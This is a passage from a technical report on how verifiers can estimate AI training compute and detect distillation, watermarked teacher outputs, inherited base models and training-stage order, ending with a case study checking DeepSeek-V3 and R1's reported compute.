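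Shen and colleagues count an update for every answer they sample, so their fit doesn't account for discarded answers. Even a perfect inversion of the fit would give about 8 × 10^22 FLOP for the run in the table above, just over a third of the compute the developer used.

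## Signs of distillation from another model

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, whereas in RL a model learns from its own. The student can gain abilities that someone else developed by training the teacher. Chen and Du (2026) note in *Poster*, a short conference paper, that Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation in February 2026. A verifier who estimates compute from benchmark scores needs to know whether a model is distilled, because a student such as DistilBERT can score far higher than its own training compute would suggest.

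### Whose compute counts

Suppose a large company trains a teacher with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A startup pretrains a student with 10 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It then buys 500 billion tokens of the teacher's output and trains the student on them.

| Work | FLOP | European Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 | Left out |
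| Writing the teacher's text | 1.0 × 10^23 | Counted, unless the text is public |
| Pretraining the student | 6.0 × 10^23 | Counted |
| Training the student on the teacher's text | 3.0 × 10^22 | Counted |

Under the guidelines, the total is 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold of 10^25. Adding the teacher's training would bring it to 1.27 × 10^25, above the threshold. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, as the teacher's training did, but it makes an exception for training a distillation teacher. The argument against counting this compute is that if one teacher had ten students, its training would be counted in full ten times.

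If the startup had instead made its student by removing layers from the teacher and training what remained, the student would have inherited the teacher's weights. The guidelines would then count the compute that produced those weights, which would put the student over the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, states that the original model's compute counts for both distilled and quantised versions. That fits quantised models, which inherit the original weights, but it contradicts the exception for distillation.

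A company that distils a teacher into someone else's finished model may not count as the model's provider. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it becomes the provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, generating the teacher's text and training the student on it take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 22% of the student's pretraining compute.

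Distillation also undermines lower bounds on training compute that are based on capability. If the student matched the teacher on benchmarks, its effective compute relative to the teacher's recipe would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who assumed that no developer could be more than 6 times as efficient as that recipe would conclude that training the student took at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the true figure.

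### Text, probabilities and reasoning traces

A student can learn from a teacher's text or from its probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 50% after some prompt, "big" 30% and "huge" 20%. Training on text shows the student one of these words. Training on full probabilities shows it all three, by minimising

loss = −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

over the whole vocabulary. This should leave a closer copy of the teacher's preferences, including among words the teacher rarely picks. But commercial APIs don't return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the method is practical mainly inside one company or with an open-weight teacher. The detection experiments below all used students trained on text.

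Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, contain much more text than the answers do. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 5,100 words per problem with its reasoning and 284 without. The paper's detection method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven public models in the main test that had trained on R1's traces. Given only R1's final answers, it identified R1 for none of them. Many providers show summaries in place of the full reasoning, which would therefore leave a verifier with little to compare.

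### Unplanned resemblances

A model from another company that claims to be ChatGPT has probably trained on ChatGPT's replies. But people have posted such replies widely on the web, so a developer could collect them without ever querying ChatGPT. The absence of such claims is equally weak evidence against distillation, because a few fine-tuning examples can teach a model its own name, much as they taught OLMo 2 which year to give.

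Shared errors are also ambiguous evidence of distillation. Two models that give the same strange wrong answer may be teacher and student, or both may have been trained on the same incorrect page. For example, models trained on outdated pages about Bangladesh's highest peak would all give the same outdated answer.

Shared phrasing is easier to test. Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then checked how often each measure identified the right teacher among four candidates.

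| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Similar meaning | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Student's loss on the teacher's text | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Fall in that loss since an earlier checkpoint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Similarity in wording identified the teacher perfectly when it was Llama, but did no better than chance, or much worse, for the other two teachers. A verifier who had tested this method only on Llama would have trusted it too much.

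Distillation from OpenAI's o1 and o3 leaves a more specific sign, because these models use unusual characters outside the basic ASCII set more often than other models do. Rawat and colleagues measured how much a model's fit to o1's text worsened when they replaced these characters with plain codes. The change was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students distilled from o1 and close to zero for most models that had probably not trained on its outputs. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was in the second group, showed a change of 0.037. The researchers treat the measure as a cue, not proof.

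### Measuring the change since an earlier checkpoint

Like the better membership tests, the measure that worked for all three teachers compares the losses of two models, here the student and an earlier model from the same family:

score = earlier model's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on it.

The drop in a student's loss since an earlier checkpoint is better evidence of which teacher it learned from than its final loss, because some teachers' text is easier for any model to predict. For example, if the student's loss fell from 0.90 to 0.60 on teacher X's answers and from 0.50 to 0.45 on teacher Y's, the larger drop points to X, even though the final loss is lower on Y's answers. To measure this, a verifier needs the weights of both versions, or an API that returns their probabilities for supplied text, but not the questions the developer used.

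The score identified the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples, so a positive result doesn't show how much the student learned from the teacher.

Deciding whether any listed model was the teacher is harder than picking the most likely one. Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin. When they removed the real teacher from the list, the test wrongly named another model as the teacher for none of the 19 students if other students of the same teacher had helped to set the margin. It did so for 5 students when they set the margin using different teachers, as a verifier investigating a new teacher would have to do. The test also missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no reasoning traces.

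Chen and Du test a single suspected teacher and calculate a false-positive rate. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. These "shadow" models show how distilled and independent students behave. The two groups overlapped on individual questions, with an AUC of 0.67, but separated completely when the researchers summed the evidence over 500 questions. The probability that an independent model would look as suspicious as the suspect is

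p = (1 + independent shadow models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + all independent shadow models).

The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. But with 50 independent models, p can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 of them, which would be expensive for a large model. The auditor must also know the student's training procedure and some of the questions it trained on, which a provider might find in its customer logs. All the independent models learned from reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can tell one teacher's reasoning from another's.

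A distilled model's confidence may also indicate which questions it was trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model generates more tokens with probability close to 1 when it answers questions from its distillation data. RL can also make answers near-certain, so this sign wouldn't distinguish distillation from RL.

### Signs the teacher's owner plants

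A teacher's owner can make copying easier to detect by watermarking the teacher's text. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the owner raises the logits of the green tokens. Unmarked text is about half green, and marked text has more. A model is very unlikely to favour the green tokens by accident, so if a suspected student does, far fewer innocent explanations remain.

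A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker version of the watermark's bias. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta called such text "radioactive". They reported that they could detect the bias in a student with open weights, with a p-value below 0.00001, when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked.

Raising every green token equally also pushes unlikely words into the text. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead favour the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn from. They can't know who the student will be, so they use a small stand-in model, the proxy. They estimate how much training the proxy on each token would raise its preference for green ones, which after some simplification gives

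boost = strength × q × (1 − G) for a green token,

boost = −strength × q × G for a red one,

where q is the proxy's probability for the token and G is its total probability for all green tokens. With four invented tokens and a strength of 1, G is 0.68:

| Token | Colour | Proxy's probability | Ordinary watermark | Antidistillation boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large" | green | 0.60 | +1 | +0.192 |
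| "big" | red | 0.30 | 0 | −0.204 |
| "vast" | green | 0.08 | +1 | +0.026 |
| "tall" | red | 0.02 | 0 | −0.014 |

The ordinary watermark boosts "vast" as much as "large", while the antidistillation boost mostly affects the choice between "large" and "big", either of which would read naturally.

To test a suspect, the owner gives it n different contexts and measures g, the average share of its next-token probability that falls on green tokens. If the suspect never trained on the marked text, the probability of a result at least this high is at most

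p = e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With 2,000 contexts and a green share of 55%, p is about 0.00005. With 500 contexts it is 0.08. A bias half as strong needs four times as many contexts for the same p, because p depends on the square of the excess over 50%. If the suspect is available only through an API, the owner can sample its next token after each context and count the green tokens.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 100 student models on marked answers to school mathematics problems and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, with only API access and a student from a different family than the proxy model, their method caught 55% of the marked students and flagged none of the 100 unmarked ones. Using an ordinary watermark caught 24%. With only 100 unmarked students tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

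At the setting that gave this detection rate, the marked teacher solved about 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Owners would therefore probably mark only answers to customers they suspect of copying, so the student's data would mix marked and unmarked text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, detection weakened steadily as the marked share of the data fell, and at small shares neither method worked well. An owner who has the student's training text can detect much smaller shares.

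In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) plant a habit instead of a statistical bias, using a hidden instruction that makes the teacher end its answers with a follow-up question. They distilled 63 small students from Llama 3.3 70B, using seven versions of the training data, and had a language model judge whether the students' answers showed the habit. When every training example contained the habit, Gemma students showed it at 89% of the teacher's rate, OLMo students at 81% and Qwen students at 45%. It was still detectable when only about 20% of the examples contained it. But the habit involves no secret key, and a developer might train a model to ask follow-up questions for ordinary reasons, so the teacher's owner would need to compare the suspect model with similar models that were not distilled from the teacher.

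Planted signs show that a student trained on the marked text, but not how the student's developer got that text. Customers may publish a teacher's answers online, where another company may collect them. Checking for these signs also requires the owner's help, since a regulator can't test for a watermark without the key.

### TokenPrint and models that share a corpus

Two models can also resemble each other by accident because they trained on the same documents, even if neither saw the other's output. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how strong that resemblance can be. Its test gives two models the same 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number of distinct tokens across the two, then averages the results over all the prompts.

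Common words such as "the" appear on many lists whatever the prompt, especially when two models share a tokenizer. To correct for this, TokenPrint also compares one model's list for a prompt with the other's list for a *different* prompt. In a small invented example with five tokens per list:

| Model and prompt | Likeliest tokens |
|---|---|
| Model A, capital of France | Paris, the, a, located, not |
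| Model B, capital of France | Paris, the, a, one, in |
| Model B, symbol for gold | Au, the, a, derived, given |

The two models' lists for France share three of their seven distinct tokens, a score of 0.43. Model A's list for France and model B's list for gold share two of eight, a baseline score of 0.25. The excess similarity is the difference, 0.18. In the real data, the baseline averaged 0.089 for pairs of models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for other pairs.

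Wu and colleagues compared 32 open models whose relationships were on record.

| Relationship | Excess | Raw score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, same training data | 0.35 | 0.48 | 3 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.33 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one family | 0.28 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 30 |
| None known | 0.17 | 0.22 | 418 |

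Two models trained separately on the same data are at least as alike as a model and its fine-tuned descendant. The three same-data pairs behind this finding are all from the Pythia family, but the pattern held for other models trained on the Pile. In a second comparison, based on the models' final outputs, Pythia models had an excess similarity of 0.43 with both GPT-NeoX-20B, which is from the same organisation, and RWKV, which has a different architecture. They scored 0.35 with Cerebras-GPT, which is from another company and uses another tokenizer. Pairs with no known relationship scored 0.15.

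Similar knowledge doesn't explain this. When two Pythia models had completed less than 1% of their training, their excess similarity was already 0.25, although they could answer only about 2% of the factual prompts.

A high TokenPrint score could therefore mean a shared corpus, a shared base or distillation. Wu and colleagues tested it on distillation by measuring how often 13 models agreed with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, on the first token of an answer. Four of the 13 had trained on R1's outputs, but these distilled models did not stand out as a group (p = 0.13), and the two models most similar to V3 were ordinary Qwen3 models, at 0.86. The clearest sign of distillation came from a controlled comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B agreed with V3 69% of the time and the version distilled from R1 did so 79% of the time. Wu and colleagues advise using TokenPrint scores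 to choose which relationships to investigate, not as proof on their own.

Comparing a student with its base, as in the Llama pair, removes any resemblance to the teacher that both inherited from the same pretraining corpus. It doesn't help when the teacher's text was already in that corpus, or when no suitable earlier checkpoint exists. Rawat and colleagues had no such checkpoint for GPT-OSS-120B, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, as the reference. They found DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview to be the most likely teachers, but both may have learned from OpenAI's o1. That model is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS, and the researchers couldn't see its full reasoning.

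## Recovering the order and size of training stages

Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint gives the best evidence of distillation, and it can also help a verifier divide the model's training into stages. A training history is a sequence of stages, each with its own data, objective (such as predicting the next token or earning a reward) and length. An inspector would need to know where post-training begins to enforce the separate cap on it in MIRI's draft treaty.

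The finished weights hold only the total:

final weights = starting weights + change in stage 1 + change in stage 2 + …

A weight that ended 0.3 above its starting value may have risen by 0.3 in one stage, or risen by 0.5 and then fallen by 0.2. Because many training histories can produce the same final weight, the verifier needs either an earlier checkpoint, which leaves fewer unknown changes, or a trace that depends on the order of training.

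### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

The difference between two checkpoints can hint at the fine-tuning text and at RL, and it can also show whether the developer used LoRA. LoRA adds to each matrix the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If the thin matrix is the column (1, 2, 3) and the wide one is the row (2, 0, 1), their product has the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3). Each row is a multiple of the first, so the change has a rank of 1, meaning it has only one independent direction.

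When a rank-16 LoRA adapter is merged into a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the difference between the old and new weights has at most 16 singular values well above zero. Full fine-tuning usually leaves thousands. The verifier looks for a sharp drop in the singular values, as when measuring a model's width. The number of values before the drop doesn't give the number of stages, because two rank-16 adapters merged one after the other can look like one of rank 32. A later stage of full fine-tuning would hide both adapters.

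The length of a stage is harder to recover. With AdamW, one step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Suppose the learning rate was 0.00001 and a typical weight moved by 0.001. If every step moved the weight in the same direction, the stage took 100 steps. If the directions were random, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the stage took about 10,000. With a learning rate 30 times lower, the gap Shen and colleagues used between supervised fine-tuning and RL, the same movement would take 3,000 to 9 million steps.

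### Recovering a base that nobody published

A developer may release fine-tuned models but keep their common base private. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several LoRA fine-tunes can be enough to reconstruct it. Each released matrix is the base plus a low-rank change, so subtracting one from another cancels the base:

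(base + change 1) − (base + change 2) = change 1 − change 2.

The difference between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base has a rank of at most the sum of their adapters' ranks. If the pairwise differences among three models have ranks of 40, 72 and 96, the smallest adapter ranks that fit are 8, 32 and 64. This method gave the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried. They then recover the base model in four steps.

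1. Average the released matrices to get a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each released matrix and keep only the largest singular values, as many as that adapter's rank. This gives an estimate of each change.
3. Subtract the estimated changes from the released matrices and average again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

Five fine-tuned models from a public website were enough to recover Stable Diffusion's weights from before fine-tuning. For the language model Mistral 7B, the researchers used 12 models after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after DPO. In the supervised case, the typical error per recovered weight was about 6 × 10^-9, compared with 5 × 10^-5 for an ordinary fine-tuned copy.

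A verifier could subtract the recovered base from each release and study the post-training on its own. But the method needs several LoRA releases from the same base. Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tuning unsolved and called it probably the hardest case. Even an exactly recovered base doesn't directly show how many tokens it was pretrained on.

The subtraction can also expose a model fine-tuned from a different base than the others. When the researchers added a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set based on version 1.5, the difference between its weights and those of every other model had full rank. A full fine-tune of version 1.5 would also have produced full-rank differences, so the verifier needs another test to tell a different base from a different kind of fine-tuning.

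### Which of two models came first

The size of the difference between two models' weights helps show how closely they are related. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, measured the distance between two models by averaging the distances between their weight matrices, layer by layer. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child links between the models. They also used it to sort sets of 105 image models into the right five families, although all the models had the same architecture.

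Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, the researchers used kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from outliers:

kurtosis = average of (weight − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (weight − mean)²]².

The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while a set of six zeros, one −2 and one 2 has the same variance but a kurtosis of 4. In the researchers' models, kurtosis rose almost steadily during broad pretraining and fell during fine-tuning on a narrower task.

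The inferred order therefore depends on what kind of training separates the models. Suppose model A has a kurtosis of 5 and model B, a close relative, has 4. The developer either fine-tuned A to make B or continued pretraining B to make A. The method assumes the kind of training is already known, but a treaty inspector might be trying to find that out.

Given this information, the method got both the link and its direction right 94% of the time for fully fine-tuned models. Accuracy was 79% on a larger family of 121 models over five generations. On Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, whose makers had documented the sequence, it got three of the four links right. All of these are image models, so the figures may not hold for large language models.

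### Later examples overwrite earlier ones

Without an earlier checkpoint or a related model, the verifier has to look for traces of order inside the final model. Language models tend to remember recent training examples better than earlier ones, because each update disturbs what previous updates stored. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this palimpsestic memorisation in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, and use it to test whether one model descends from another.

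1. Draw a random sample of 64-token sequences from the suspected ancestor's training data and note when each appeared in training.
2. Measure the log probability that the suspect model gives each sequence.
3. Subtract the log probability that an unrelated reference model gives it, as in the better membership tests.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these results and the order of training.

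If the developer shuffled the data, a model with no connection to that training run should show a correlation of about zero. A real descendant typically shows a correlation between only 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs large samples. For n sequences and a small correlation ρ, the result is about ρ × √n standard errors from zero. The table shows how many sequences are needed to reach six standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tries.

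| Correlation | Sequences needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,600 | 230,000 |
| 0.01 | 360,000 | 23 million |
| 0.001 | 36 million | 2.3 billion |

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia descendant and 5 million for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower for all but six models. The three weakest results among the Pythia descendants came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text.

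The trace also survives much further pretraining. The order of OLMo 7B's first pass over the data was still detectable after 544 billion more tokens, with a p-value below 10^-10 from 64 million query tokens. For a later version, after 2.3 trillion more tokens, it took 256 million query tokens to get a p-value below 10^-4. These results imply correlations of about 0.006 and 0.002. In principle, the rate of fading could be used to estimate how much training followed a given stage. But the two models were trained on different data, and nobody appears to have calibrated this method.

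The documentation for Pythia 2.8B "deduped" lists the deduplicated Pile as its training data, but the test showed that the model's memorization matches the order of the original Pile, with a p-value of 10^-60.

This test is useful for checking a declared training history, because an invented order would show no correlation. It can't discover an order that the developer keeps secret, and few developers publish theirs. The test would still be valid if a developer disclosed the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. But a true order for that part would pass even if the developer had not disclosed a later training stage.

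It may be possible to recover the order of training stages without using the original data order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a Llama model of about a billion parameters on facts about 16,000 people under invented names, in six batches one after another. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell names in the first batch from names in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names it had never seen. After the model was trained for 30 more passes over all six batches mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

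The direction that separated old names from new was roughly the same in independent runs. A verifier could therefore fine-tune a copy of a model on invented facts in a known order, find the direction, and see where real facts fall along it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest trying this on pretraining data but did not test it, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Position along the direction also depends on the amount of training. When they trained one batch for 15 passes instead of 5, its names moved towards the "recent" end, so a verifier could mistake a subject that the developer covered heavily for one that came late.

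### Predicting training settings from the weights

Another approach is to train thousands of small networks with different optimisers, learning rates and data, then train another network, called a meta-classifier, to predict those settings from the weights alone. Researchers test the meta-classifier on networks it hasn't seen.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to two studies from 2020. Gabriel Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 image classifiers with three to five layers and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights. Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues trained 120,000 three-layer classifiers and predicted each one's test accuracy from its weights, with an R² above 0.98. According to the survey, both accuracy and training settings can be effectively predicted from weights in collections like these.

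Reliable meta-classifier predictions for a large language model might, for example, supply the learning rate, weight decay and batch size needed to estimate training steps from the shrinkage of unused embedding rows. But according to the 2026 survey, researchers have validated these methods mostly on small and medium-sized networks. The vision-transformer collection it lists has only 10 pretrained models and 240 fine-tuned ones.

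A meta-classifier for frontier models would need many labelled examples of similar size. A thousand reference runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take 10^27 FLOP in total. Training the meta-classifier on small networks instead is risky, because many existing meta-classifiers fail on architectures they haven't seen. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct answer for one unusual model. If the examples were all trained with AdamW or an older optimiser, the meta-classifier would have to assign a model trained with Muon to one of those two.

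### Pruned and continued models

A model can inherit most of its training from another model and still look like the product of a short training run. In 2023 Mengzhou Xia and colleagues cut Llama 2 7B to 2.7 billion parameters by removing whole rows and columns from its matrices, then trained the smaller model on about 50 billion tokens. A developer could do this secretly and declare only the last stage.

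| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Training after pruning | 2.7 billion | 50 billion | 8.1 × 10^20 |

The declared figure would be about 100 times too low under the European Commission's guidelines, which count the compute behind inherited weights.

The verifier can't subtract one model from the other because their matrices have different shapes. The model-tree method loses only 4 points of accuracy when 90% of the weights are pruned, but it compares models with the same architecture. The verifier would first have to work out which of Llama's rows and columns were kept. That is feasible for a suspected public parent but not for one that the developer never released. Without the parent, the main clue is that the model performs better than expected for one trained on 50 billion tokens, which could also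 result from distillation or better data.

A verifier can more easily detect that a developer started from someone else's base model if that model is public. When two developers independently train the same architecture, they start from different random weights and their final weights are far apart, so a close match to the public model is strong evidence that the developer started from it. The verifier can then add the base model's known training compute to the total.

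The length of the continued training can be almost impossible to determine. Suppose a developer continues training a 70-billion-parameter base model after a treaty takes effect and claims to have made only a brief update. A typical weight has moved by 0.001, and each step used a million tokens. If the learning rate was 0.00001, the earlier range of 100 to 10,000 steps implies between 4.2 × 10^19 and 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, well below MIRI's post-training cap of 10^23. If the learning rate was 30 times lower, the top of the range is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far above the cap. The learning rate can't be determined from the two checkpoints alone.

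## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test case

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and those of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. It also described their training in unusual detail. Critics soon claimed that it had understated the cost or copied an American model. Outsiders can compare both claims with the finished weights.

### What DeepSeek reported

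DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates a cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), itemises that cost.

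| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, trained from V3's base model by RL alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing supervised examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek's arithmetic is correct apart from one trivial mismatch. The V3 report gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 trillion tokens at that rate take 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, which gives the reported 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek describes R1's own run as about 4 days or roughly 80 hours, but 80 hours is 3.3 days, and four full days would add $16,000 to the cost.

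After R1's release, investors sold technology shares because they feared for the dominance of companies such as Nvidia, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on January 27, 2025. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types, and put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion.

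### From weights to FLOP

A verifier can check V3's size without DeepSeek's help. Of V3's 61 layers, 58 contain experts. Each of these layers has 256 routed experts, 8 of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. Each expert consists of three 2,048-by-7,168 matrices, which hold about 44 million weights in total.

- All routed experts: 58 × 256 × 44 million ≈ 654 billion weights.
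- Experts active for one token: 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion weights.
- Attention matrices in all 61 layers: about 11 billion weights.

The shared experts, the attention matrices, the embedding tables and the three layers without experts bring the total to 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. A file that accompanies the weights sets the number of routed experts used per token to 8. A verifier can test this setting by running the model with other values, which should make its predictions worse.

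With the reported token count, the standard formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using total parameters instead would give an estimate 18 times as large. The formula also leaves out some computation. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead as well as one, using an extra layer that can be discarded after training, and this probably added a few per cent to the compute. The stage on longer texts processed about 126 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total, but used 4.5% as many GPU-hours, probably because of attention over long texts, which the formula ignores.

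The token count is the weak point because it comes only from DeepSeek. Without it, a verifier could use the earlier range of 1 to 36 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 would have needed 45 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 4.5 trillion to cross the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Judging from the weights alone, V3 was therefore likely below the European threshold, but it could have been on either side of the treaty limit.

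### Comparing the FLOP with the GPU-hours

Dividing the FLOP by the pretraining hours gives the speed at which each chip must have worked:

3.3 × 10^24 / (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second.

Utilisation is this speed as a share of the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format and the chip version.

| Assumed peak | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
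|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, SXM version | 989 | 35% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, PCIe version | 1,500 | 23% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, SXM version | 1,979 | 17% |

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses the middle row. The V3 report describes nodes of eight chips joined by a switch, with 132 processing units per chip, which fits the SXM version better. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit and kept attention and a few other parts in higher precision, so the last row applies to most of the work. The familiar figure of "about a third" overstates DeepSeek's efficiency because it compares mostly 8-bit work with a 16-bit peak.

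None of these figures is suspiciously high. Meta reached 38% to 41% of the 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, according to notes in Epoch AI's database. Critics accused DeepSeek of underreporting its GPU-hours, which would make utilisation look implausibly high. Even at the SXM chip's full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that.

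Epoch AI found it harder to explain why the run was so expensive than why it was so cheap. It attributes the expense to the traffic between chips in a mixture-of-experts model. Each token's vector of 7,168 numbers, at 2 bytes each, has to reach 8 experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens that is about 10^20 bytes, which would take 11 days over the cluster's main network at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. The experts' results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass repeats the traffic, so communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four nodes, and ran much of the remaining communication at the same time as computation. It also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic.

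A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the Llama model's 30.84 million, a ratio of 11. This is almost exactly what the standard formula predicts, since the Llama model has 11 times as many active parameters and trained on about 5% more tokens. The paper attributes V3's performance partly to better algorithms and mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. V3 is surprisingly good for its compute, but its GPU-hours need no special explanation.

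This is still a check of DeepSeek's figures against each other.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | Weights |
| 14.8 trillion tokens | DeepSeek |
| 2.664 million GPU-hours | DeepSeek |
| Chip model and number format | DeepSeek |
| Peak speed of the chip | Nvidia |

If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens for 5.4 million GPU-hours and then halved both figures in its report, the calculated utilisation would be the same. The check rules out only reports that give too few hours for the number of tokens.

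### A test of the token count that nobody seems to have run

The V3 report gives the settings needed to estimate the token count from how far weight decay has shrunk the unused embedding rows. The expected factor is about

e^(−decay × sum of the learning rates over all steps).

DeepSeek reports a weight decay of 0.1, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.006, batches of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens after an initial ramp, and the full learning rate schedule. These imply about 240,000 steps and learning rates that sum to about 44. An unused embedding row would shrink from a length of 0.51 to about 0.006, or 1.2% of its starting length. With half the tokens and a schedule of the same shape, it would end at about 0.056, nine times longer.

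A verifier could measure the length of the unused rows in the public weights in an afternoon. The test assumes that DeepSeek applied weight decay to those rows, and it relies on settings that DeepSeek reported. But a false token count would require a false schedule that also predicts the correct row length, which is harder to invent than two numbers with a plausible ratio.

### Capability as a check

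Part of the disbelief came from V3's benchmark scores. V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's own tests, while Epoch measured 51% for Llama 3.1 405B. The rough one-benchmark formula from the section on capability converts V3's score to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 55 times the estimate from weights and tokens and above even the Californian threshold.

The benchmark estimate is almost certainly the wrong one, and it would have led a regulator with only an API and a benchmark score to investigate the wrong company. Epoch AI's full method had already overestimated the compute of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, by 4.6x. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute but performs significantly worse, which it attributes to architectural improvements that the Llama model lacks. V3 is also not on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

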